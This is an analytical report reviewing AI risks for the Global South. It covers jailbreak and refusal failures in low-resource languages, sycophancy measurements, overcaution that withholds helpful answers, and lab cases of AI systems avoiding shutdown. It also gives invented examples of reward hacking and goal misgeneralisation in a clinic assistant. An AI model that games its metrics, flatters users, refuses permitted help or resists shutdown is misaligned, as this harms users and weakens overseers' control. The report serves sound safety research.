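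Abungu and colleagues also fear that AI could help people make biological weapons. The number of deaths in any outbreak depends partly on how soon health workers notice it and how many patients they can treat. Countries with weak disease surveillance and few nurses would therefore suffer more, whether the disease came from an animal, an accident or an attack. Deaths also depend on whether people trust health workers. Segun and colleagues describe how false beliefs about Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020 led people to refuse treatment and even attack health workers. Better surveillance and greater trust in clinics would save lives even if no one ever used AI to cause an outbreak.

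### Dictatorship and manipulation

Dictators need many people to watch, censor and punish their opponents. AI could do much of this work more cheaply by monitoring dissidents online, blocking what they write and sending them threats. Abungu and colleagues add that such a regime might last because machines that obeyed their owner would not overthrow the ruler or refuse to fire on a crowd, as generals and soldiers sometimes do.

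These researchers see Southern countries as vulnerable because many have recently had repressive governments and still have weak courts, poorly funded civil society groups and little enforcement of privacy law. By 1980, about 25 of Africa's 45 countries had been under one-party or military rule. But many of these regimes later fell, so past dictatorships don't reliably predict how long a future one would last.

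Governments already use the simpler tools. Police in Uganda said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there and in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will use such cameras against critics. These cameras don't need frontier AI. Rich countries use AI surveillance too, and the United States reportedly has hundreds of AI-powered towers along its border with Mexico. There is no evidence yet of a regime surviving because machines replaced disloyal soldiers, which is the most distinctive part of the argument.

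A government could manipulate people to stay in power, but companies, foreign states and AI systems themselves could also manipulate people. Abungu and colleagues expect future systems to know a great deal about each user and to converse so naturally that people treat them as friends. Users would then follow the systems' suggestions without noticing the influence.

Abungu and colleagues argue that people in the Global South are more vulnerable because they trust AI more and have had less schooling. One survey found higher trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in rich countries, although Abungu and colleagues exclude China from their definition of the Global South. High trust may also be reasonable where an AI tool is more useful than the alternatives. And online surveys tend to miss people with little education, so the people who reported high trust may not be the ones with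 less schooling.

Segun and colleagues offer two election cases. In the much weaker one, they write that AI-altered audio and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. They cite a BBC article from July 2022, a month before the vote, whose title is about misinformation on academic qualifications. That is weak support for a claim about altered audio. None of the false material could have come from ChatGPT, which was not released until November 2022.

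The other case is Ghana's presidential election of December 2024. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation, which had used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts. This case did involve a leading company's model, but Segun and colleagues describe it as an attempt and don't say that it changed any votes. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know how many voters saw the comments and how they would have voted without seeing them.

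### Cultural subordination

Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, which contains far more about some societies than others. Developers then often train the models on people's ratings of the models' answers, or on a written set of principles, and both reflect the values of whoever provides them. Abungu and colleagues expect that if governments, schools and businesses everywhere adopt these systems, people in the South will live with software that treats Western norms as the default and will gradually adopt those norms themselves.

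The early steps have some support. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that found more secular values in GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers than in GPT-3's, and attributed the change to training on human ratings. Segun and colleagues cite another that found ChatGPT mostly reflected American values. Both studies tested models that are now old, and because they measured what the models write, they can't show whether users' values change.

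Training models further on local material is an obvious remedy, and Segun and colleagues expect the adapted models to be more accurate and less biased. Abungu and colleagues doubt that more training can change a model's basic assumptions, and they argue that a language can survive while the culture around it remains subordinate. Segun and colleagues also warn that if companies support only profitable African languages, speakers of the others could fall further behind their neighbours.

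### Loss of control

The last pathway is misalignment. Abungu and colleagues fear that AI systems with unintended goals might avoid being shut down, gather resources and eventually seek power over people. The United Nations panel's laboratory cases of AI systems trying to avoid a shutdown make the early steps more credible. However, trying to avoid a shutdown in a laboratory is very different from being able to defeat every human attempt to stop the system.

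This pathway does not depend on any weakness particular to the South, but Abungu and colleagues say mass deaths there would be especially unjust because other countries developed the technology and got most of the benefit. They add that many Southern communities have traditions of care for future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Concern about human extinction is therefore not foreign to the South, though it is seldom the main concern in Southern writing on AI.

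### The African risk profile

Segun and colleagues instead take three categories from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and fill them with African examples. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, malfunction covers technical failure, and systemic risk covers the wider effects of AI on society. The table compares their list with the six pathways.

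| Danger | Abungu and colleagues | Segun and colleagues | Does it need frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and export income | Yes | Yes | For complex work |
| War and armed groups | Yes | Yes | Not for existing drones |
| Repression and surveillance | Yes | Yes | Not for facial recognition |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Yes | Only for personal persuasion at scale |
| Cultural subordination | Yes | Outside the main risk list | Partly |
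| Human extinction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack and fraud | As part of war | Yes | For the most skilled attacks |
| Abuse of women and girls | No | Yes | No |
| Unreliable or biased systems | Only cultural bias | Yes | No |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | As part of economic decline | Yes | Partly |
| Pollution, energy and water use | No | Yes | Partly |

Both lists include "loss of control", but with different meanings. The International AI Safety Report treats it as a malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Segun and colleagues put it under malicious use, beside the fear that armed groups could hijack military technology, so their concern is that the wrong people would control the weapons. A government would guard its arsenals to prevent this, but that would not protect against a misaligned model.

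Their list also includes harms that the six pathways leave out but that already happen and matter a great deal to the people affected. Fraudsters in Ghana use ordinary tools to imitate the voices of relatives and steal mobile money, and people use ordinary image generators to make sexual pictures of women, particularly journalists and politicians, without their consent.

Some entries have little to do with AI. Segun and colleagues cite reports that hackers stole footage from security cameras at the African Union, which illustrates the danger of relying on foreign equipment more than any danger of AI. They also cite 62 million tonnes of electronic waste for 2022, a figure that covers every kind of device. Anyone assessing what frontier AI adds to Africa's problems would have to exclude such entries.

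### A cyberattack on a small state

Of the risks on either list, a cyberattack could most easily become a sudden national emergency. Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, had such an emergency in 2022, with no known help from AI. In April, the criminal group Conti locked computer systems at the finance ministry and demanded $10 million, then $20 million. The government refused to pay. Tax and customs systems were offline for around two months, and exporters had to use paper forms.

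President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office. At the end of the month, another group attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. Staff went back to paper records, and patients missed thousands of appointments.

Press reports at the time put business losses at about $30 million a day. Two months at that rate would cost $1.8 billion, or about 2.6% of Costa Rica's GDP, though companies probably reduced their losses as they found workarounds. Even this emergency would fall short of the 5% threshold that Ireri and colleagues propose. Reaching it would have taken almost four months of losses at the same rate.

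AI could make such attacks worse by making them easier to repeat. Abungu and colleagues expect it to automate the search for weaknesses and let attackers target many systems at once. Segun and colleagues add that many government websites are already poorly protected. They cite 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last three months of 2024, but such counts usually include automated probes that never get in, so they are a poor measure of damage. Costa Rica had technical help from the United States, Spain and others, but there might not be enough experts to help ten small countries if criminals attacked them all in the same month.

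The same skills can help defenders, so it matters who can use the most capable models first. When a company restricts a model that is very good at finding security flaws, its chosen partners can repair their own software before criminals obtain a similar model. A small state benefits if a partner fixes a widely used operating system, but a tax system written by a local contractor gets no such protection unless the state's own security team, or someone it trusts, can use the model too. Companies that restrict these models could publish how many government security teams have access in each country, and offer to scan essential systems for governments that have none. Until they do, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the restrictions protect small states or leave them further behind.

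### Which danger should come first?

Cecil Abungu co-wrote both lists, but they lead to different priorities. The 2024 paper argues that Southern governments should prepare for highly capable systems in particular, and that general concern about AI isn't enough. Segun and colleagues worry that powerful countries, by focusing on technical dangers, could overlook social and economic ones.

Finance ministers in Manila and Niamey could also reasonably prioritize different risks. AI might shrink the Philippines' outsourcing industry within a decade. Niger has little outsourced work to lose, but it has very few health workers and an insurgency, so an outbreak or cheaper weapons may be the greater threat there.

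Several of these dangers are at least as serious in rich countries. Business Today (2026) reports a World Bank estimate that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. But Congress could tax many of the companies that profit from AI to support Americans who lose their jobs to it, whereas the Philippine government would have to negotiate with Washington for a share.

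## Do safeguards built mainly in English protect people who use other languages?

Several of the severe risks that African researchers list, including incitement and help with weapons, depend partly on whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers do most of this refusal training in English. If it doesn't carry over to other languages, a militia could get help in Hausa that the same model would refuse to give in English. A model can also fail a Hausa speaker who wants nothing harmful, by misunderstanding the question or giving a garbled answer. Weak refusals and poor command of a language endanger different people and need different remedies, though writers often treat them as one problem.

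### Why refusals may not carry over

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in English can also protect Hausa speakers if the model has learned that a Hausa request means the same as its English equivalent. The model may not reliably learn this if there was little Hausa in its pre-training, the first stage of learning from text. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies and attribute the problem to uneven pre-training and a shortage of answers rated by native speakers. The available text can also be poor. Global Voices (2026) describes websites in small languages that are full of machine-translation errors, which developers then collect as training material.

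Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether training a model to refuse harmful requests in English also makes it refuse them in other languages. They retrained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that no longer had working safeguards. They then sent each model 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. After English-only training, the larger model gave harmful answers to about 1% of requests in English and five other widely used languages. The rate averaged 9% across the six less common languages, including 20% in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages cut that average to under 1%.

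The smaller model, however, gave harmful answers to 3% of requests in the less common languages after English-only training and 6% after training in all 12. The multilingual training also used 12 times as many examples, so the larger model may have improved partly because it had more training data. Although people across the South speak English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the experiment included no African or Asian language.

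Developers who adapt a model to a local language can also accidentally weaken its safeguards. In 2025 work reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan found that this can happen even when all the new training text is harmless.

Many people also mix languages in a single sentence in everyday speech, which adds another difficulty. In one collection of hostile posts from Kenya, only about 8% were purely in Swahili, so a test written in textbook Swahili would resemble few of them.

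Some harms are also specific to a place. A slur against an Indian caste or a Kenyan ethnic group may have no English equivalent, and a literal translation may look harmless. Local harms can also be physical. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave Hausa users false information that toxic local products were safe for people. English-speaking testers would have had little reason to ask about those products.

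Translated tests can miss such harms and introduce errors. In one international test, a prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian team judging the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Another prompt asked in Telugu, a language of southern India, whether a man in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika, which few Telugu speakers would need to ask.

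Translating into English can still be useful. Bell and colleagues, whose study is also covered in Lemofouet and colleagues' review, found that for most low-resource languages, translating a message into English and then checking it for toxic content worked better than checking the original with a multilingual tool. English safeguards can therefore protect people who use other languages to some extent, provided the translation keeps whatever made the message harmful.

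### Which languages the research covers

In 2025, Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on the safety of language models and found a persistent and growing gap between English and other languages. Even languages with plenty of digital text received much less attention than English. In the same year, Röttger and colleagues counted 144 safety datasets, which are collections of examples for training or testing models, and found that 113 (78%) were only in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues report both findings. The other 31 datasets include at least one language besides English, but it is unclear from the count how many cover Hausa or Quechua.

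In an August 2026 audit, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets and recorded who had written the examples. The table shows the best material they found for each kind of harm. "Native" means that people wrote the examples in that language, and "adapted" means that native speakers reworked a translation to fit the culture.

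| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or machine-written | Native | Translated |

Neither African language had any native examples about self-harm or sexual content. People often discuss both topics indirectly, so a translated test may contain none of the phrases that a suicidal teenager in Kano would use. However, the amount of text in a language doesn't explain every gap. Swahili had native examples of misinformation and French had none, because researchers had responded to a particular election.

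Large numbers can also make test material look better than it is. One Swahili collection contains 101,014 items, but its creators merged three earlier collections, so a developer who used all four would be testing on much of the same text twice. Another team produced material in ten African languages with the same software and checks for each, including one native speaker who reviewed 20 samples. On the team's measure of translation quality, the Swahili policy documents scored 93, but the Hausa ones scored 66, below the team's minimum of 70. The team released the Hausa documents anyway. Its Hausa dialogues scored 93, which suggests that better Hausa policy documents were possible.

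Material from local sources has problems too. When Kenyan fact-checkers sorted hostile posts into "derogatory", "exclusionary" and "dangerous", their agreement score was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Onuoha and colleagues think the categories, which other researchers designed for comparing countries, didn't match distinctions that Kenyans make. The posts may also have been hard to judge. Hiring local reviewers is therefore not enough if they have to apply someone else's categories.

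The audit depends on judgment, since one person rated each part of a dataset. It also covers only three languages and leaves out fraud, so it can't show how common these gaps are across the Global South.

### The joint government tests

The most international evidence comes from a network of AI safety institutes and other government offices, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first joint exercise tested models' abilities, including how well they performed in 14 languages, but not their safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports the results of the second, which tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Kenya was the only African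 participant.

The full set had about 700 prompts per language, but some tests, including the Cantonese one, used only part of it. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, they accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's, and the acceptance rate in every language was within roughly 10–15% of the rate in English.

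That average gap is modest, but some of the gaps within it are larger. When prompts tried to get around the safeguards, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Swahili, Japanese and Korean. In some categories the two models' Swahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points, so for a Kenyan, the choice of model may matter at least as much as the choice of language. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language with one model and 14 points below with the other.

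The exercise also tested a common shortcut, using another AI model to grade the answers. The automated grader disagreed with people about 19% of the time in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. A company that relied on such a grader could overestimate how safe its model was.

These results were published in 2026, but a first summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), appeared in February 2025, so the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Most languages had only one test run and a few reviewers. The network's third exercise, on AI agents, included 156 tasks in Swahili about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. According to Onuoha and colleagues, Swahili was among the three languages in which automated and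 human judgments differed most.

The evidence for Hausa is much weaker. In a 2026 test by Faruna that the audit describes, refusals fell from about 90% in English to 40% in Hausa. But the test had only 14 requests per language, and no second Hausa speaker had checked them.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can also do harm through sycophancy, which means agreeing with false or dangerous opinions. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in six open models across 38 languages and 33 topics, with about 1.1 million tests in total.

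They didn't ask the models to write anything. For each opinion they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which the model considered more likely. The score of a reply with N tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) is the average log-probability of its tokens:

S = (1/N) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

If the agreeing reply had the higher score, the model counted as sycophantic on that test. The table gives the percentage of tests on which this happened. Languages with little text included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and those with almost none in the later stages of training included Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

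| Model | Plenty of text | Little text | Almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The gap was about as wide for dangerous subjects, such as illegal activities, as for harmless ones, such as entertainment. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on the subjects where people need it most.

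Some of these results may reflect poor comprehension, though. A model that understood nothing and favoured each reply half the time would score 50%, and three of the six models scored between 55% and 57% in the last column, so they may have been close to guessing. Some models agreed with dangerous opinions more than 70% of the time in Khmer and Lao, well above chance, but a model unfamiliar with the language could also favour the agreeing replies because of their wording. Asking the same models simple factual questions in Khmer, in the same two-reply format, would help separate these explanations.

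Shah and colleagues attribute the problem partly to how models split words into tokens. A model whose token vocabulary suits English splits a Khmer word into many small pieces, which may make its meaning harder to recover. Sycophancy rose with this splitting in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. But languages that are split heavily also tend to have little training text, so we can't tell from this pattern which of the two is responsible.

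### Who loses helpful answers?

Safety training can make a model too cautious. A farmer who asks how to store a poisonous pesticide away from children may get a refusal, or an answer without the useful details. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether this overcaution affects speakers of different languages equally.

One study compared four open models with versions of the same models without safeguards. This comparison allowed for the possibility that a model may already be worse at Thai than at English. The tests used harmless questions that sounded risky, 300 in each of six languages: English, Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. Another AI model then chose the more helpful of the two answers. The study measured how much safety training reduced helpfulness by the share of comparisons in which the answer from the version without safeguards was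 chosen.

For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English, and for Llama 3.3 the difference was smaller. In many cases, users of other languages got both less protection from the training and less helpful answers. Refusals explained only part of the drop in helpfulness. Even when both versions answered, the one with safeguards often gave fewer practical steps and covered less.

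Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. The version without safeguards won 57% of comparisons in English but an average of 48% in the other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that often failed to respond outside English, so users avoided the loss of helpfulness but were also less protected. They nevertheless write in their summary that users of other languages "consistently" lose more helpfulness, which isn't true of Qwen3. A company that measured only helpfulness could mistake Qwen3's weak safeguards for well-judged ones.

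### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

In some respects, safeguards built mainly in English have protected people who use other languages. Researchers showed in 2023 that safeguards were much easier to defeat in low-resource languages, as Lemofouet and colleagues recount. According to Onuoha and colleagues, Marx and Dunaiski repeated earlier tests on commercial models in 2026 and found that developers had largely fixed this weakness for single messages. In longer conversations in these languages, however, the models still gave harmful responses between 42% and 71% of the time. Those rates show that the safeguards were weak, but without the matching English figures, we can't tell how much of the weakness was due to language.

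Progress also depends on which languages a developer works on. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which is designed for Indian languages, were almost as resistant to sycophancy in languages with little text as in those with plenty. But Sarvam-M had the largest increase in sycophancy of any model in languages outside its training, so this progress benefits Tamil speakers but not Khmer speakers.

Newer versions of a model don't always protect users more evenly across languages. Qwen2.5's safety training worked about equally well in all six languages, but its successor Qwen3's worked less well outside English. The Qwen3 model was also less than half the size, which may explain the difference. Apart from Marx and Dunaiski's work, these studies used open models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for the leading commercial models of late 2026. Developers of those models could settle the question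 by publishing refusal rates and error rates for each language they claim to support.

### Medical mistranslations in Tigrinya

Orembo's example of antibiotics mistranslated as insecticides concerns Tigrinya, which more than 10 million people speak, mainly in Ethiopia and Eritrea. A similar example involves confusion between smallpox and syphilis. Both probably come from the November 2025 study of medical translation by Nigatu and colleagues. The study's abstract identifies the software only as "a publicly available MT [machine translation] system" and gives no date for the tests.

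An earlier study, *Error Analysis of Tigrinya*, examined Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and Lesan, but it wasn't about medicine, so it doesn't show that any of them made these mistakes. The examples show that translation software has made dangerous errors in Tigrinya, but without the system's name and the test date, they can't show that a current chatbot would make them.

The underlying shortage of data is well documented. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) reports that most translation studies for the language used fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences, and that mistranslations and omissions were still common.

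There is firmer evidence for another African language, Nigerian Fulfulde. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives examples of Google's Gemini translating it into English. A question about shortness of breath became "Is it okay if your breath runs out?" A sentence about common ways to measure mortality became "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." Refusal training would not have prevented this misinformation, because nobody had asked for it. In many other cases, Gemini simplified medical terms without necessarily getting them wrong.

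### How incompetence changes the risks

Poor command of a language can make a model less useful to people who want to do harm. In the joint government test, a model gave a muddled answer to the Telugu question about the man in Yokohama. The answer switched into English and included a claim that the actress Reese Witherspoon lived in Reykjavik. A model that writes like this can't give a criminal reliable instructions in Telugu, and clumsy incitement is unlikely to persuade many readers. This protection is limited, because a criminal who also knows English doesn't need the model to write good Telugu.

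People who speak only a language the model handles badly are the most exposed to accidents. A nurse who reads English might notice that a translated dose makes no sense, but a patient's mother who doesn't might have nothing to compare it with. The table shows how the two failures combine.

| Command of the language | Refusals | Risk of misuse | Risk of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | Lower | Lower |
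| Good | Weak | Highest | Lower |
| Poor | Strong | Lowest | Higher |
| Poor | Weak | Limited by bad answers | Higher |

A test that counts only harmful instructions would rate an incoherent model as safe. Evaluators therefore need separate scores for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones correctly and producing nonsense. During the joint test, Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" label for answers that didn't fit their categories, and they recommend adding others for nonsense and mixed languages.

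The table also suggests that improving a model's Hausa without improving its refusals in Hausa should make accidents rarer but misuse easier. Developers would therefore need to retest refusals whenever a model becomes much more fluent in a language.

Weak refusals in one language can also endanger people who don't speak it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that safety training can weaken outside English. It applies this warning to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to serious cyberattacks.

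## Does misalignment itself differ from place to place?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but complies in Hausa isn't doing what its developers intended, so it is misaligned in a small way. But a failure that appears in Hausa isn't necessarily a kind unique to Hausa. Ireri and colleagues divided training into its parts, looked for something specifically African in each, and found no distinctively African form of misalignment.

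### The argument that misalignment is universal

Training is a search for the version of a model that scores best on some measure. A developer needs a search method, a type of model to adjust, and a definition of a good output. That definition comes largely from data.

The usual search method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its score. The mathematics is the same everywhere, so a fault in the method would appear in both Lagos and London. African developers also use the same model designs as everyone else, such as the transformer, which underlies today's chatbots. Each design has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to pick up some patterns more readily than others, and these don't depend on where the developer works.

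Preferences, customs and living conditions differ between Kenya and Canada, so data from the two countries differ too, and training data strongly influence how a model behaves. Ireri and colleagues accept this but say the result is only distributional shift, in which unfamiliar conditions expose flaws the model already had. They conclude the same about further training on African data, because it changes the data and the scoring but not the ways training can fail.

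On this account, Africa matters because so little of the training data comes from there. A system trained only on data from rural Rwanda could fail in Boston for the same reason.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Ireri and colleagues name two familiar failures but give no examples, so the ones here are invented. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Suppose a developer trains a clinic assistant to reduce the number of patients who return within a week, assuming that cured patients won't come back. In a city where sick people do return, the score is a fair guide. In a district where the bus fare costs a day's wages, many sick people stay at home. An assistant trained there could raise its score by referring patients with difficult cases to a hospital they can't reach.

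In goal misgeneralisation, a model competently pursues the wrong goal because that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour during training. Suppose the assistant learned from clinics that always had the recommended drug in stock. The goals "get the patient the recommended drug" and "get the patient the best treatment available" would have earned the same scores. If the assistant learned the first goal and a clinic ran out of the drug, it might find the drug at a pharmacy 80 kilometres away and book the patient's journey there, even though the clinic had a good substitute in stock.

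Evaluators could find the stock problem by testing the trained model in a simulated clinic with empty shelves. The return-visit problem arises earlier, when training pushes the system towards a higher score, so someone has to check what the score means locally before training starts.

Both examples fit the argument that the mechanisms are universal, but they also show its limits. Ireri and colleagues write that a model will exploit a faulty measure wherever people use it. But whether the fault is worth exploiting can depend on bus fares. The mechanisms may be the same everywhere while the failures an evaluator has to find are quite local.

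### Is there one "true" human distribution?

Ireri and colleagues argue that African data can't create a new kind of failure because every dataset is a sample from a single "true" distribution of humanity. They justify this by saying that people everywhere share the same basic needs, intellectual abilities and drives. The only work they cite for the single distribution is a 1995 book on statistical learning by Vladimir Vapnik. Statistical learning theories typically assume that examples come from one fixed distribution because the proofs need it, so the assumption is not evidence that Kenyan and Canadian preferences come from the same distribution.

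Pooling everyone's answers into a single distribution requires deciding how much each group counts, and statistics can't determine which weighting is right. The World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981, includes a forced choice between freedom and security. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou et al., 2026) reports that 90% of Jordanians chose security, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. If the two countries count equally, 60% of the pool prefers security. If they count by population, the figure is about 32%, close to the 30% among Americans alone.

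The main conclusion holds without the premise, because distributional shift requires only two different distributions, which don't have to come from a common source. Without the premise, though, we can't treat every difference in data as a technical problem of specifying the goal properly and getting the model to generalise. If people disagree about the goal, more data will give a more accurate picture of their disagreement but won't resolve it.

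*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. A model that always offers secular comfort may be doing exactly what its developer intended and still be wrong for a religious user. Misalignment is usually defined by what developers or users intend, so the definition gives two answers when developers and users want different things.

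Many safety questions don't depend on disagreements about values. A family in Amman and one in Austin may disagree about freedom and security, but neither wants an assistant that poisons patients, deceives its supervisors or resists being switched off.

### Whose answers do models give?

Researchers usually measure whose values a model reflects by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with people's. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled an early dataset for this, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,556 questions in two international surveys. They tested one model from Anthropic, their own company. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. The model had learned mostly from English text, and North Americans had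 supplied most of the human feedback.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, put 144 questions from the World Values Survey to models that included GPT-5 and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries. For each question the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and W measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the country's. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. It wasn't especially close to Chinese opinion either. Origin may still matter in other ways, since *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites work by Buyl and colleagues that found ideological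 differences among 19 models according to where they came from.

Jian and colleagues instead tested how well a model can imitate people from a given country. They told nine open models to answer 160 questions as people from 59 countries, such as a young woman in Iraq. Accuracy was generally higher for richer countries with more internet use, and it was low for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. This correlation doesn't show that wealth or internet use caused the difference. The overall gaps were also fairly small, with countries' scores typically varying by only 3–5% around each model's average. But small average gaps can hide very large errors on single questions, as the table shows. The Russian example comes from Durmus and colleagues.

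| Country and answer | Share of people | Share according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable | About 31% | 74% |
| Iraq: I trust my family completely | Over 95% | About 40% |
| Jordan: security matters more than freedom | 90% | 0% when asked in English, 79% in Arabic |

The model in the Iraqi example was also wrong about Americans, predicting about 40% when the real figure was about 60%. The Russian error went the other way, towards a stereotype. Models can therefore misrepresent a country by making it seem too American or by exaggerating how different it is from the US.

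The language of the question mattered a lot in the Jordanian example. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the answers most similar to the opinions of people who speak those languages. Liu and colleagues tested more models with a different method and found that using the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

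Zhang and colleagues studied everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, instead of survey questions. About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between replies that expressed different values, and the researchers compared these choices with the replies of 21 models. In English, all 21 models consistently favoured secular values and individual self-expression, and their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. People disagreed widely within every country, including the United States. The models may therefore serve a religious American as poorly as a religious Indian, and national averages would not show either problem.

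Models can also learn more about a country than their usual answers show. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between models' usual answers and those of people in 13 settings, including Kenya, India and Egypt. Telling GPT-5.4 where the user was from closed about 2% of the gap, while asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer closed about 21%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, each approach closed about 6%.

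### Why a match with surveys isn't alignment

Small changes to the test can alter the result. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also revisited work by Mazeika and others in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The main findings didn't hold up once the models could answer that they had no preference.

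How closely a model appears to match a country's opinions also depends on how the program picks words from the model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared a Mistral model's answers with American opinion. The distance was 0.022 when the program sampled from the likely words, about the same as between some Western countries. It rose to 0.188, more than twice the distance between Germany and Iran, when the program always took the most likely word. Even the close match was misleading, because the model's answers to different questions were linked in ways that human answers aren't.

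A model can also score well by giving answers near the middle. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for all countries clustered there. This may help explain DeepSeek-R1's high score for Chile, since the average of all countries' answers was even closer to Chilean opinion than the model's answers were.

The surveys also have weaknesses. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites Alemán and Woods's warning that the World Values Survey doesn't support meaningful comparisons of values outside advanced post-industrial democracies, which would exclude most of the Global South. Opinions also change. *ChronoCulture* (2026) found that when questions gave no date, more than half of each model's answers best matched a survey older than the latest one.

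Even a perfect match with national opinion might be undesirable. GlobalOpinionQA includes a question on whether men make better business executives than women. In a country where most people agree, a model that matched national opinion would repeat that view to a young woman who asked for career advice. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether models should match the people they serve.

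Users disagree about how important value alignment is. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 models. Participants rated the importance of different qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Qualities such as factual accuracy averaged between 86 and 89, while value alignment averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, so the figures may not hold worldwide.

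Above all, survey answers are weak evidence about the failures that Ireri and colleagues describe. A model could match Kenyans' survey answers exactly and still send the patient 80 kilometres for a drug she doesn't need.

### What would Ubuntu change?

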